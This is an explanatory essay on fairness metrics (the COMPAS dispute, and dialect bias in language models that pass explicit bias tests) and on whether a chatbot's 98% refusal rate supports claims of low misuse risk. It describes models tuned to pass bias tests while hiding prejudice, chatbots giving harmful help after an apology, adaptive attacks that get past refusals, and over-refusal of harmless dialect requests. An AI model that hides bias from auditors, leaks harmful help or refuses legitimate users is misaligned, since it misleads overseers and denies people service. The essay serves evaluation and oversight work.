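COMPAS, a risk tool used in American courts, became the test case for these formulas. ProPublica, an American news organisation, reported in 2016 that COMPAS's developer, Northpointe, derived the scores from 137 questions and kept the exact calculation secret. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016) compared the scores of more than 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their recidivism over the next two years.

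Police arrested 61 per cent of the people COMPAS predicted would reoffend, according to Privacy International's *ProPublica analysis finds bias in COMPAS criminal justice risk scoring system*. The tool was wrong about equally often for Black and white defendants, but in different ways. Among people who were not arrested again, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk score. Among people who were arrested again, white defendants were nearly twice as likely as Black defendants to have a low-risk score. ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants.

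Northpointe replied that COMPAS had equal predictive values, meaning that about the same share of each race were arrested again among the people it rated high-risk. Chouldechova confirmed this for the cut-offs that mattered in the dispute, and found that COMPAS was also approximately calibrated.

Both sides could be right because the base rates differed. In the data Chouldechova used, 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants were arrested again. If predictive values and false negative rates were equal across the two groups, her identity implies that the false positive rate would be about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. The actual gap was larger, mainly because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of rearrests among Black defendants.

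ProPublica counted scores above 4 out of 10 as "high risk", a cut-off some critics thought was too low. Chouldechova also found a significant imbalance with a cut-off of 7. Differences in criminal record explained only part of the imbalance. Among people with no new arrest, the odds of a high-risk score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants, and still 1.72 times as high after she adjusted for age, sex, earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge.

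How much this matters depends on what a court does with the score. Suppose a judge gives flagged defendants twelve months in prison and releases the others. With the false positive rates in the table above, people who would not have reoffended spend, on average, about 1.6 months longer in prison if they belong to group A. If a flag leads to a place on a job training scheme, a wrong flag may benefit the defendant. Chouldechova's analysis of harm covers only cases where a high score brings a stricter penalty.

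Northpointe's criterion alone is also weak protection against discrimination. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, imagine a bank that wants to refuse loans to Black applicants, who tend to live in areas with high default rates. The bank scores everyone by postcode alone. If Black and white applicants in the same area default equally often, the scores are perfectly calibrated, but the bank turns away Black applicants it could have identified as creditworthy from their income and credit history.

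### Base rates that count arrests

The base rates in the COMPAS dispute are rates of new arrests, which leave out many crimes. Chouldechova cites FBI figures for 2015, when police cleared 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19.4 per cent of property crimes.

If police catch one group more often, the measured base rates can differ even when both groups behave the same way. Suppose that 60 per cent of both Black and white defendants reoffend, and that police arrest 85 per cent of the Black reoffenders and 65 per cent of the white ones. The arrest rates would then be 51 and 39 per cent, as in Broward County. Suppose also that 59 per cent of flagged people in each group are arrested again, and that police catch flagged reoffenders as often as other reoffenders in the same group. About 69 per cent of the flagged Black defendants would have reoffended, compared with 91 per cent of the flagged white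 defendants. COMPAS would look equally reliable for both groups while holding Black defendants to a stricter standard.

These figures are invented, and nobody knows the true ones. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that police arrest Black and white people at different rates for the same offence, particularly for minor drug crimes. Researchers often use arrests for violent crime instead, because they believe these are less distorted. In Broward County, the arrest rates for violent crime were 21 per cent for Black defendants and 12 per cent for white defendants, which is some evidence that biased arrests don't account for the whole gap. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) reports an important problem in the two-year data that ProPublica compiled, so the exact base rates need caution.

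None of the fairness metrics can reveal this kind of error if they use arrests as the true answer, just as comparing predictions with costs could not reveal the flaw in the hospital software.

### Equal by race and by sex, but not by both

A fairness metric can also oversimplify. Suppose a lender receives 100 applications from each of four groups and approves the following numbers.

| | Men | Women | Total |
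|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 70 | 30 | 100 of 200 |
| White applicants | 30 | 70 | 100 of 200 |
| Total | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 200 of 400 |

The lender approves half of the applicants of each race and half of each sex, so it meets demographic parity for both race and sex. But it approves Black men more than twice as often as Black women. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, give a more extreme example in which a program accepts every Black man and every white woman and rejects everyone else. They call this *fairness gerrymandering* and note that it can be deliberate or accidental. Error rates measured separately by race and by sex can hide the same pattern.

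Kearns and colleagues found similar gaps when they applied standard machine learning methods to real data. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes a later experiment in which common techniques for making programs fairer often equalised results for each characteristic separately but still left substantial gaps for combinations of characteristics. A developer who trains a program only on the totals for each characteristic therefore can't assume that its results will be fair for the combinations.

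Checking every subgroup quickly becomes a large task, because 18 yes-or-no characteristics can be combined in 262,144 ways. Kearns and colleagues proved that finding the worst-treated subgroup can be computationally hard, but ordinary learning methods often find it in practice. In their procedure, one algorithm looks for the subgroup with the largest gap and another adjusts the program to reduce that gap. On crime data with 18 protected characteristics, the procedure roughly equalised false positive rates across a very large family of subgroups, and the program could still make useful predictions.

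An imperfect program cannot treat every conceivable subgroup equally, because the people it got wrong are themselves a subgroup. Someone has to choose which subgroups count, and people in those left out may not accept the choice.

### Models that avoid naming race

Many tests of bias in language models mention a group by name and check what the model writes about it. A developer can train a model to pass such tests, and the model may then write favorably about Black people whenever someone mentions race. Passing these tests doesn't show how the model treats a Black user who never mentions race.

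According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), Hofmann and colleagues found in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024) that models gave comparatively positive descriptions of African Americans when the text named their race, but negative judgements when only the dialect implied it. The gap was especially large for newer models trained with human feedback, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

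This looks like a Goodhart failure. A model's remarks about race may once have been a fair guide to its wider prejudice, but they became a poor one after developers trained models to make only acceptable remarks. The comparison doesn't prove that the training caused the gap, since GPT-4 differs from older models in many other ways. *Dialect vs Demographics* also cites evidence that African American Language makes up between 0.007 and 0.18 per cent of the documents in major training datasets, and that reward models, which developers use to steer a chatbot's answers, often score other dialects higher.

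Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, tested models' housing-related judgements in four kinds of English: Standard American English, African American Vernacular English, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. They found bias linked to both race and the prestige of the dialect, and warn that an auditor who reads only what a model writes can miss this bias.

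*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and Pooja C., 2026) used pairs of tweets with the same intended meaning, one in Standard American English and one in African American English. Models associated the two dialects with different stereotypical traits. The bias grew when a model saw both tweets together and when the prompt named the dialects, so explicit labels don't always reduce bias. Additional training reduced the average bias for some traits when the model judged one tweet at a time, but not consistently when it judged pairs. An employer who asks a chatbot to compare two applicants is closer to the paired case, so a test on single texts could falsely reassure that employer.

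### When identical treatment is the mistake

A simple way to test for bias is to change the group named in a question and see whether the answer changes. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* that the answer sometimes should change. In one of their questions, a shop forbids employees to wear anything on their heads, and the model must say which item the shop may refuse to allow, a baseball cap or a hijab. American law requires employers to reasonably accommodate religious practice, so the correct answer is the cap, and a model that treats the two items alike is wrong.

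A review of 37 fairness benchmarks for language models found that 32 rewarded identical treatment. The same study introduced 16,000 questions, half of which call for distinguishing between groups and half for treating them the same. A model that always answers "no difference" would get every question that calls for the same treatment right and all the others wrong.

Ten models took the test in late 2024. The two that did best on older fairness benchmarks, Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o, scored at least 0.95 on those but seldom above 0.75 on the new measures. Telling models to be unbiased usually made them worse at recognising real differences. For example, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would then say that neither sex was.

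Wang and colleagues acknowledge that multiple-choice questions may not predict what models do in other tasks, and that much of their material is specific to the United States. Half of their benchmarks also depend on disputed value judgments, such as whether a stereotype about a disadvantaged group does more harm than one about another group. The factual questions are better evidence, because even someone who rejects those judgments should want a model to know employment law.

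Ignoring differences between men and women can also distort a risk score. Corbett-Davies and Goel found that women in Broward County with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended less than half the time, while men with the same score did so more than 60 per cent of the time. Women with a 7 were about as risky as men with a 5. A court that used the same cut-off for both would detain some women who were less risky than men it released. For this reason, Wisconsin uses separate risk tools for men and women.

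### Can equal error rates do harm?

Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that error rates are a poor guide to discrimination even when a program estimates everyone's risk correctly. Suppose a court detains anyone with at least a 25 per cent risk of committing a violent crime. In group A, 100 people have a risk of 50 per cent and 100 have a risk of 10 per cent. In group B, 20 people have the higher risk and 180 the lower. The court applies the same rule to everybody, but its false positive rate is 36 per cent in group A (50 of the 140 people who would not commit a violent crime) and 6 per cent in group B (10 of 172). The rates differ because of how many people in each group are far above the threshold. Economists call this the problem of *infra-marginality*.

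To equalise the rates, the court would have to use different thresholds for Black and white defendants. Corbett-Davies and Goel calculated that in Broward County, if 25 per cent were the best threshold for everyone, the best way to equalise false positive rates would be to use thresholds of 17 per cent for white defendants and 31 per cent for Black defendants. They reverse the two figures in their text, but this must be a slip, because they conclude that white defendants would face the stricter rule. The court would detain a white defendant with a 20 per cent risk and release a Black defendant with a 30 per cent risk. Since people who commit violent crimes usually know their victims, much of the additional crime would fall on Black communities.

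A false positive rate can also improve for bad reasons. Suppose a court detains 300 of the 1,000 Black defendants who would not commit a violent crime. Police then start arresting people for minor drug offences, and 500 more low-risk Black defendants come before the court, which releases them all. The false positive rate falls from 30 to 20 per cent, although nobody is better off and 500 more people have been arrested.

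Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) extended the argument in a later version with the same title. They proved that, under a broad range of assumptions about what a university values, several popular definitions of fairness lead it to admit a class that is both less diverse and less academically prepared than it could otherwise admit. They want institutions to weigh a policy's consequences directly instead of requiring it to satisfy a formula.

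Moritz Hardt and colleagues argue that requiring equal error rates gives developers a reason to collect better information about the group for which a program makes more mistakes. Corbett-Davies and Goel answer that worse information didn't cause the unequal error rates in Broward County. Their model ranked a random reoffender above a random non-reoffender 76 per cent of the time for Black defendants and 75 per cent for white defendants. They could equalise the false positive rates by discarding information about Black defendants until the figure for that group fell to 57 per cent, barely better than the 50 per cent expected by chance.

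That answer works for predictions about the future, where even the best program will be wrong about many people. It is less convincing for face recognition. Two photographs either show the same person or they don't, and a better algorithm can come close to perfect accuracy for everyone. Perfect accuracy is one of the cases in which the fairness conditions don't conflict. A large gap in error rates between groups is therefore good evidence of a fault in the face recognition algorithm.

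Another reply is that a single threshold treats equally risky people alike only if the risk estimates are right. If the estimates predict arrests, and police arrest one group more readily, the court unknowingly applies a different standard to each group. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept this, but think the remedy is to predict a better outcome, not to equalize error rates. They also concede that detaining a Black defendant might do more social harm than detaining a white one, which could justify different thresholds.

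Chouldechova's work supports a more moderate defence of error rates. Error rates measure how often people who would not have reoffended are penalised, which matters to those people even if nobody discriminated against them. Chouldechova suggests that accepting unequal predictive values may sometimes be best, and found that allowing even a small difference lets a designer reduce the gap in error rates much further. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on what happens to the people flagged, which few fairness metrics measure. In Rismani and colleagues' review, 46 per cent of AI ethics measures concerned fairness, and 87.5 per cent of those assessed the model or its output.

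Legislators have already considered requiring a particular fairness metric. Corbett-Davies and colleagues mention a 2019 Idaho bill that would have required pretrial risk tools to have equal error rates across groups. It did not pass. If it had, and base rates differed, courts would probably have had to use either a less informative tool or different thresholds for different races, a practice that is constitutionally suspect in the United States.

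## Checking whether a risk metric can support a decision

Suppose a developer has to decide whether to open a new chatbot to anyone with an email address or only to customers whose identity it has checked. Its staff write 1,000 harmful requests in English and send each one to the chatbot once. Another language model marks 980 of the replies as refusals, and the developer announces that "the model refuses 98% of harmful requests, so misuse risk is low". Guidance exists for testing such a claim. Most of it comes from NIST, and all of it is voluntary.

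### The construct and the missing requests

Misuse risk depends on at least three quantities. Let *A* be the number of harmful attempts, *s* the share of attempts that bring useful help, and *h* the average harm the help adds to what the person could have done without it. The expected harm is *A* × *s* × *h*, and a refusal rate is evidence only about *s*. If one chatbot refuses 98 per cent of 100,000 harmful requests a month and another refuses 90 per cent of 1,000, the first gives 2,000 harmful answers and the second gives 100.

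The AI RMF divides its Measure function into numbered subcategories, and NIST's companion Playbook suggests actions for each. *Framing the Risk Management Framework* (Winters and Fergusson, 2023), written for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, lists these actions. Under Measure 2.5, an organisation should document the assumptions behind a measurement, so that its proxies accurately reflect the concept. Under Measure 1.1, it should document which of its identified risks it will not measure, and justify the omission. The developer would have to write that it has no figures for *A* or *h*. A reader would then see that two of the three quantities are missing, though the chatbot would be no safer. The gap would not necessarily reflect neglect, since NIST accepts in an outline for a testing standard that some characteristics can be tested in theory but not feasibly in practice.

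The evidence about *s* depends on which requests the staff wrote. NIST's draft guidance on automated benchmark tests, AI 800-2, starts with defining the objective and choosing a benchmark, then covers running the test and reporting the results. NIST acknowledges that such tests cannot meet every objective. It released the draft on January 30, 2026 and took comments until March 31, according to its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. It does not seem to have published a final version.

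A guide to automated tests from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government bodies that evaluate AI, doesn't cover refusal testing or how to interpret results, so a developer who follows it would need guidance on both from elsewhere.

NIST's AI 800-3, a finished report from February 2026, covers the statistics of evaluation. Evaluators often publish one accuracy figure without saying which of two quantities it measures, according to NIST's *New Report*. *Benchmark accuracy* is performance on the questions in the test, and *generalised accuracy* is performance on the wider population of similar questions. NIST asks evaluators to state which one they mean, because the two have different uncertainty.

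If the 1,000 requests are independent, the margin of error around 98 per cent is about 0.9 percentage points. Suppose instead that the staff thought of 50 requests and reworded each 20 times, and results for rewordings of the same request have a correlation of 0.5. The variance is then 1 + 19 × 0.5, or 10.5, times as large. The test gives about as much information as 95 independent requests, and the margin grows to about 2.8 points.

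NIST also recommends considering a statistical model that separates variation between questions from variation between attempts at the same question. It tried this on results from 22 language models, which averaged about 83 per cent on each of two sets of reasoning problems but answered the same question more consistently in one set than in the other.

Chatbots with the same refusal rate can pose different risks. Suppose a developer sends a chatbot 1,000 requests, once each, and it refuses 98 per cent. The chatbot might always answer the same 20 requests and always refuse the rest, or it might answer any request 2 per cent of the time. The developer can't tell which from this test. In the first case, someone who sends a single request 50 times gets nothing unless it is one of the 20. In the second, the chance of at least one answer is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 per cent, if the attempts are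 independent.

No statistical model can account for requests that are unlike anything on the list. A person might ask five innocent questions about chemistry and combine the answers, or keep changing a request until it works. NIST (2026) warned in a March presentation that security benchmarks often overestimate how well models resist attackers who adapt. Its testing centre built a system that searches for strong attacks and measures how much effort they take. That work concerns attacks that hijack AI agents, but people who want a chatbot's help with a crime can adapt too.

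### Scoring, and agreement with other tests

A chatbot can apologise and then give the instructions anyway, or agree and give a recipe that doesn't work. A grader that looks for apologies would mark both wrongly. To check, the developer could have people reread all 20 answers marked as failures and a random 200 of the 980 marked as refusals. Suppose they find that 5 of the 20 failures were useless to a criminal, and that 6 of the 200 refusals contained usable instructions. At that rate, about 29 of the 980 refusals would be hidden failures. Added to the 15 real failures already counted, that makes about 44 harmful answers, or 4.4 per cent, more than twice the published rate. Because 200 is a small sample, the number of hidden failures could be from about 11 to 63.

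People can't always tell whether an application has broken its rules either. In the pilot of ARIA, NIST's programme for Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI, trained readers judged conversations with seven applications submitted by five organisations. Before calibration, they could not decide whether the application had broken its rules in 111 of 741 judgements (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, NIST, 2025). ARIA also counts it as a violation when an application withholds information that its rules permit, which the fictional developer's test ignores.

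The pilot compared three kinds of testing. In model testing, NIST sent fixed prompts. In red teaming, people tried to make the application break its rules. In field testing, people used it for an ordinary task, such as planning a trip. The table gives NIST's three example results for validity and reliability, on a scale where 10 is the highest risk.

| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing | Overall |
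|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| TV guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

Fixed prompts alone would have put the travel planner's risk at a quarter of its overall score, but for the meal planner they gave the highest score of the three kinds of test. In all three examples the overall score equals the worst result, so a good result in one kind of test can't offset a bad one in another. NIST warns against comparing the applications with one another, because each had a different task. The evidence is also limited, since there were only three fixed prompts for the TV guide, five for the travel planner and eight for the meal planner.

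In the pilot, red teamers tried to make the TV guide reveal plot twists, a proxy for private, proprietary and dangerous information. This is a safe way to practise, but an application that withholds plot twists may still reveal instructions for making poison.

The developer could add red teaming, which covers attackers who adapt, though the result depends on the testers' skill and how many hours they get. Field testing shows whether the chatbot refuses reasonable requests, but it barely tests malicious use because few ordinary volunteers intend harm. A second refusal benchmark would also help if it used a different format, since Desai and colleagues found that sharing a format predicted agreement between benchmarks better than sharing a concept did.

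### Incentives, secret tests and published answers

The developer will earn more if it opens the chatbot to everyone. Its own staff wrote the requests, trained the chatbot and chose the grader, so they could raise the score without intending to deceive anyone, for example by fixing only the failures they saw. Under Measure 1.3, the Playbook suggests separate testing teams and a check on whether testers have an incentive to find risks. A separate team is less likely to favour the chatbot, but it still works for the developer.

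An outside body could test the chatbot on questions the developer has never seen, as NIST does with models in its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a testbed with sequestered data. In the programme's road map of July 24, 2026, NIST (2026) invites organisations to supply unpublished datasets and developers to submit models, and promises to publish the scores with their uncertainty. The programme is in the first of four phases and started with three tests and results from one model. The tests concern quantum dots, genomics and events in videos, so the programme can't yet check a refusal rate. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* cautions that results on its tasks should not be expected to carry over to new data and tasks.

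Keeping questions secret limits contamination, but it doesn't fix a poor definition or a bad grader, and it stops outsiders from finding such flaws. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* shows what outsiders can find when they have every question and answer. It analysed a part of the bAbI benchmark that is supposed to test deduction with puzzles about which animal fears which. When a statistical method grouped the questions by how models did on them, all 240 questions with the answer "sheep" fell into one group, and 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf" fell into another. Some models may have tended to answer with certain animals regardless of the puzzle, which nobody could have seen from the total score.

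The same kind of release might show that 18 of the chatbot's 20 failures concerned poisons, but it can't include requests that nobody wrote. To limit the risk that developers train on what is released, the paper suggests that evaluators hold back some questions, give access only to verified researchers, or publish after a fixed delay. It also argues that the extra work is modest because evaluators already have the answers, though it says that maintaining a shared archive takes sustained effort.

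Releasing a refusal test in full would reveal the requests that got past the model's refusals and the dangerous answers they produced, so a responsible developer could probably offer access only to verified researchers. Outside scrutiny would then depend on who decides which researchers get access.

### Languages, groups and the decision

The developer tested only English. Measure 2.2 in the Playbook suggests breaking results down by groups such as regions and ethnicities, and Measure 2.11 suggests deciding in advance what to do if the differences exceed an acceptable level. Suppose the developer tests five languages and finds refusal rates of 98, 98, 97, 97 and 70 per cent. The average is 92 per cent, but the lowest rate matters more for misuse because people can translate their requests into that language.

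Refusals of harmless requests need separate figures. If the chatbot refuses 1 per cent of harmless questions in standard English and 8 per cent in a dialect, speakers of the dialect get a worse service, and a nurse among them may be refused an answer about a drug overdose. Retraining the chatbot to refuse more could raise its refusal rate for harmful requests to 95 per cent in the language where that rate is lowest, but make the service for dialect speakers even worse. To show whether that has happened, the developer has to report refusals of both harmful and harmless requests for each group.

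How good a risk metric needs to be depends on the decision it will support. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (NIST AI 200-2, 2026 draft) applies this idea to test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). It outlines a four-stage method in which an organisation starts from its own objectives and then assembles tests that produce data on them. NIST took comments on the draft from August 7 to October 6, 2026. The method should prevent a developer from picking a convenient test and looking for a use for the result afterwards, but the developer can still choose easy objectives.

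The refusal rate is good enough for some decisions. If next month's version of the chatbot refuses only 940 of the same 1,000 requests, the drop is far too large to be chance, and engineers should find out what changed. They don't need to know how many criminals use the chatbot to decide that. But the refusal rate is not enough to justify opening the chatbot to strangers, who are harder to trace and ban than verified customers, because the developer has not tested it against anything like the attempts a determined stranger would make.

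### What would show the claim false

A developer that believes misuse risk is low should be able to say, before testing, what result would change its mind. For example, it might promise to keep a chatbot restricted if skilled red teamers, given an hour per request, get usable instructions for more than 5 per cent of the test requests. Such a promise makes a bad result harder to explain away.

A randomised trial could test whether the chatbot adds much to what people can already do. Researchers might give internet access to everyone and the chatbot to a randomly chosen half, then compare how well the two groups do on a harmless laboratory task that needs similar skills to a dangerous one. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a workshop paper from a machine learning conference, offers 33 guidelines for such trials.

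The guidelines set a significance level of 0.005 for new causal claims, which is stricter than the usual 0.05. If 10 per cent of people succeed without the chatbot and 20 per cent with it, a trial needs about 330 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. At the usual level, it would need about 200. A smaller trial could easily find no significant difference even though the chatbot doubles the success rate, and the developer could present that result as good news.

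People in the group without the chatbot may also secretly use another one, which the guidelines list as a problem. If 30 per cent of them do, and the other chatbot helps just as much, the group's success rate rises from 10 to 13 per cent. The measured effect then shrinks from 10 points to 7, which makes the chatbot look safer than it is.

A trial is the only one of the developer's tests that provides evidence about *h*. It leaves *A* unknown, and its result applies only to one version of the chatbot, one task and one kind of volunteer. Trials are also hard to compare because organisations mean different things by "uplift", the usual name for the effect. According to the guidelines, the UK's AI Security Institute uses the word for help to people who want to do harm, while OpenAI has used it for improvements from one model to the next.

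After release, the developer can monitor what people do with the chatbot. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which NIST published in March as AI 800-4, collects the difficulties of doing this from three workshops and 87 papers. The report is final, but it describes problems for researchers to solve and is not guidance for companies.

Monitoring can reveal kinds of request that the test left out, and it is the developer's only direct evidence about *A*. But Rao and colleagues report that even a tool built to analyse conversations cannot definitively establish what a user intended. For example, a question about pesticides could come from a farmer or a poisoner. Correct labels for checking the chatbot's answers are often late, expensive or unavailable, and collecting more detail about users invades their privacy. Monitoring also finds harm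 only after the system's release. If anyone can download the model, the developer may never see how people use it.

### The claim as an argument

Following Kane's approach of validating an argument instead of a test, the claim can be written out like this:

1. The grader marked the replies correctly, so 98 per cent of them gave no usable help.
2. The 1,000 requests are a fair sample of harmful requests in English, so the rate for similar requests is also about 98 per cent.
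3. People who intend harm get usable help about as rarely, even if they retry, rephrase or switch languages. **(Weakest premise)**
4. The help they do get adds little to what they could do without the chatbot.
5. Few enough people will try that the total expected harm is small.
6. So misuse risk is low enough to open the chatbot to anyone.

The developer has no evidence for premises 3, 4 and 5. Premise 3 is the weakest because there is also evidence against it. Attackers adapt, the developer never tested retries, and safeguards vary by language. Premise 4 might well be true if the chatbot only repeats what is in public libraries, and the trial could help settle it. If premise 1 is in doubt, it is the easiest to fix, since the developer can have people reread a few hundred replies in a week.

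The evidence so far supports a smaller claim, that the chatbot gave usable help with roughly 4 per cent of the 1,000 English requests on this list, each sent once. The developer has not measured how the chatbot responds to persistent attackers or in other languages, how many people will try to misuse it, or how much its help adds to what they could do without it. If the developer reported these gaps with the result, a buyer could see which tests to ask for next.

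### Gaming the checks

A company could reduce these checks to a form by writing a paragraph on validity, marking red teaming as done and attaching a list of unmeasured risks that nobody reads. People would then treat the form as a measure of care, and companies would learn to complete it well. Participants in the workshops that Rao and colleagues describe raised a similar worry. They named Goodhart's law as a major obstacle to good monitoring, and one asked how anyone can trust a company's checks on its own compliance when there are so many failures.

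One workshop participant complained, by contrast, that an organisation can take months to approve a study of how people use a system, even when the study is exempt from the usual review of research on human subjects. A long form can therefore take time away from the research it is supposed to encourage.

Checks are harder to fake if someone outside the company repeats a random sample of them, because the company can't know in advance which ones to do properly. Suppose a company has to answer eight questions about a metric for each release and fakes two of the answers. An inspector who picks two of the eight at random and redoes the work has about a 46 per cent chance of picking at least one fake. If the company does this for three releases, the chance that the inspector picks at least one fake rises to about 85 per cent.

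This works only when someone can redo the work behind an answer. An inspector can reread the chatbot's replies but can't easily verify that the staff thought hard about which requests were missing. It also doesn't address questions that the form leaves out. Rao and colleagues mention the *streetlight effect*, in which people search where data is easy to get, like someone looking for lost keys under a lamp. A company that fills in the whole form honestly can still do this, so at least some of the outside testers should be free to ignore the form and test whatever they like.

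### Whether regulators should act on weak measures

Suppose a regulator believes that one in five models of this kind is high-risk, and that 90 per cent of low-risk models and 60 per cent of high-risk ones would pass the 98 per cent test. By Bayes' rule, a pass lowers the probability that a model is high-risk from 20 to about 14 per cent, while a failure raises it from 20 to 50 per cent. So a regulator can have good reason to restrict a model that fails a weak test but little reason to trust one that passes.

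Whether the test should affect the decision depends on how much damage each mistake does. If opening a high-risk model does three times as much damage as restricting a low-risk one, the regulator should restrict any model with more than a 25 per cent chance of being high-risk. It would then open a model that passes and restrict one that fails. If the damage is ten times as great, the limit falls to about 9 per cent, and the regulator should restrict the model whatever the result. Waiting for a better test is then reasonable only if the regulator keeps the model restricted in the meantime.

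The case for waiting is that a weak measure can get worse once it has legal force. If developers train their models to pass the test until 98 per cent of low-risk and 95 per cent of high-risk models do so, a pass lowers the probability that a model is high-risk only from about 20 per cent to 19.5 per cent. The public may still take a pass as official approval. A rule may also outlast the technology it was written for, and Rao and colleagues quote one paper's prediction that today's standards will be inadequate within a year.

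But if a regulator waits, the developer decides for itself, using the same weak measure and with more to gain from a favourable reading. It seems better for the regulator to act on the measure in ways that are easy to reverse. It could restrict a model for three months after a failed test, require the developer to disclose what it hasn't measured, and give the rule an expiry date so that someone has to recheck whether the test still works. This helps much less when the developer plans to let people download the model, since it can't take the copies back. In that case the regulator has to decide before release, and a 98 per cent refusal rate is too little evidence for that decision.
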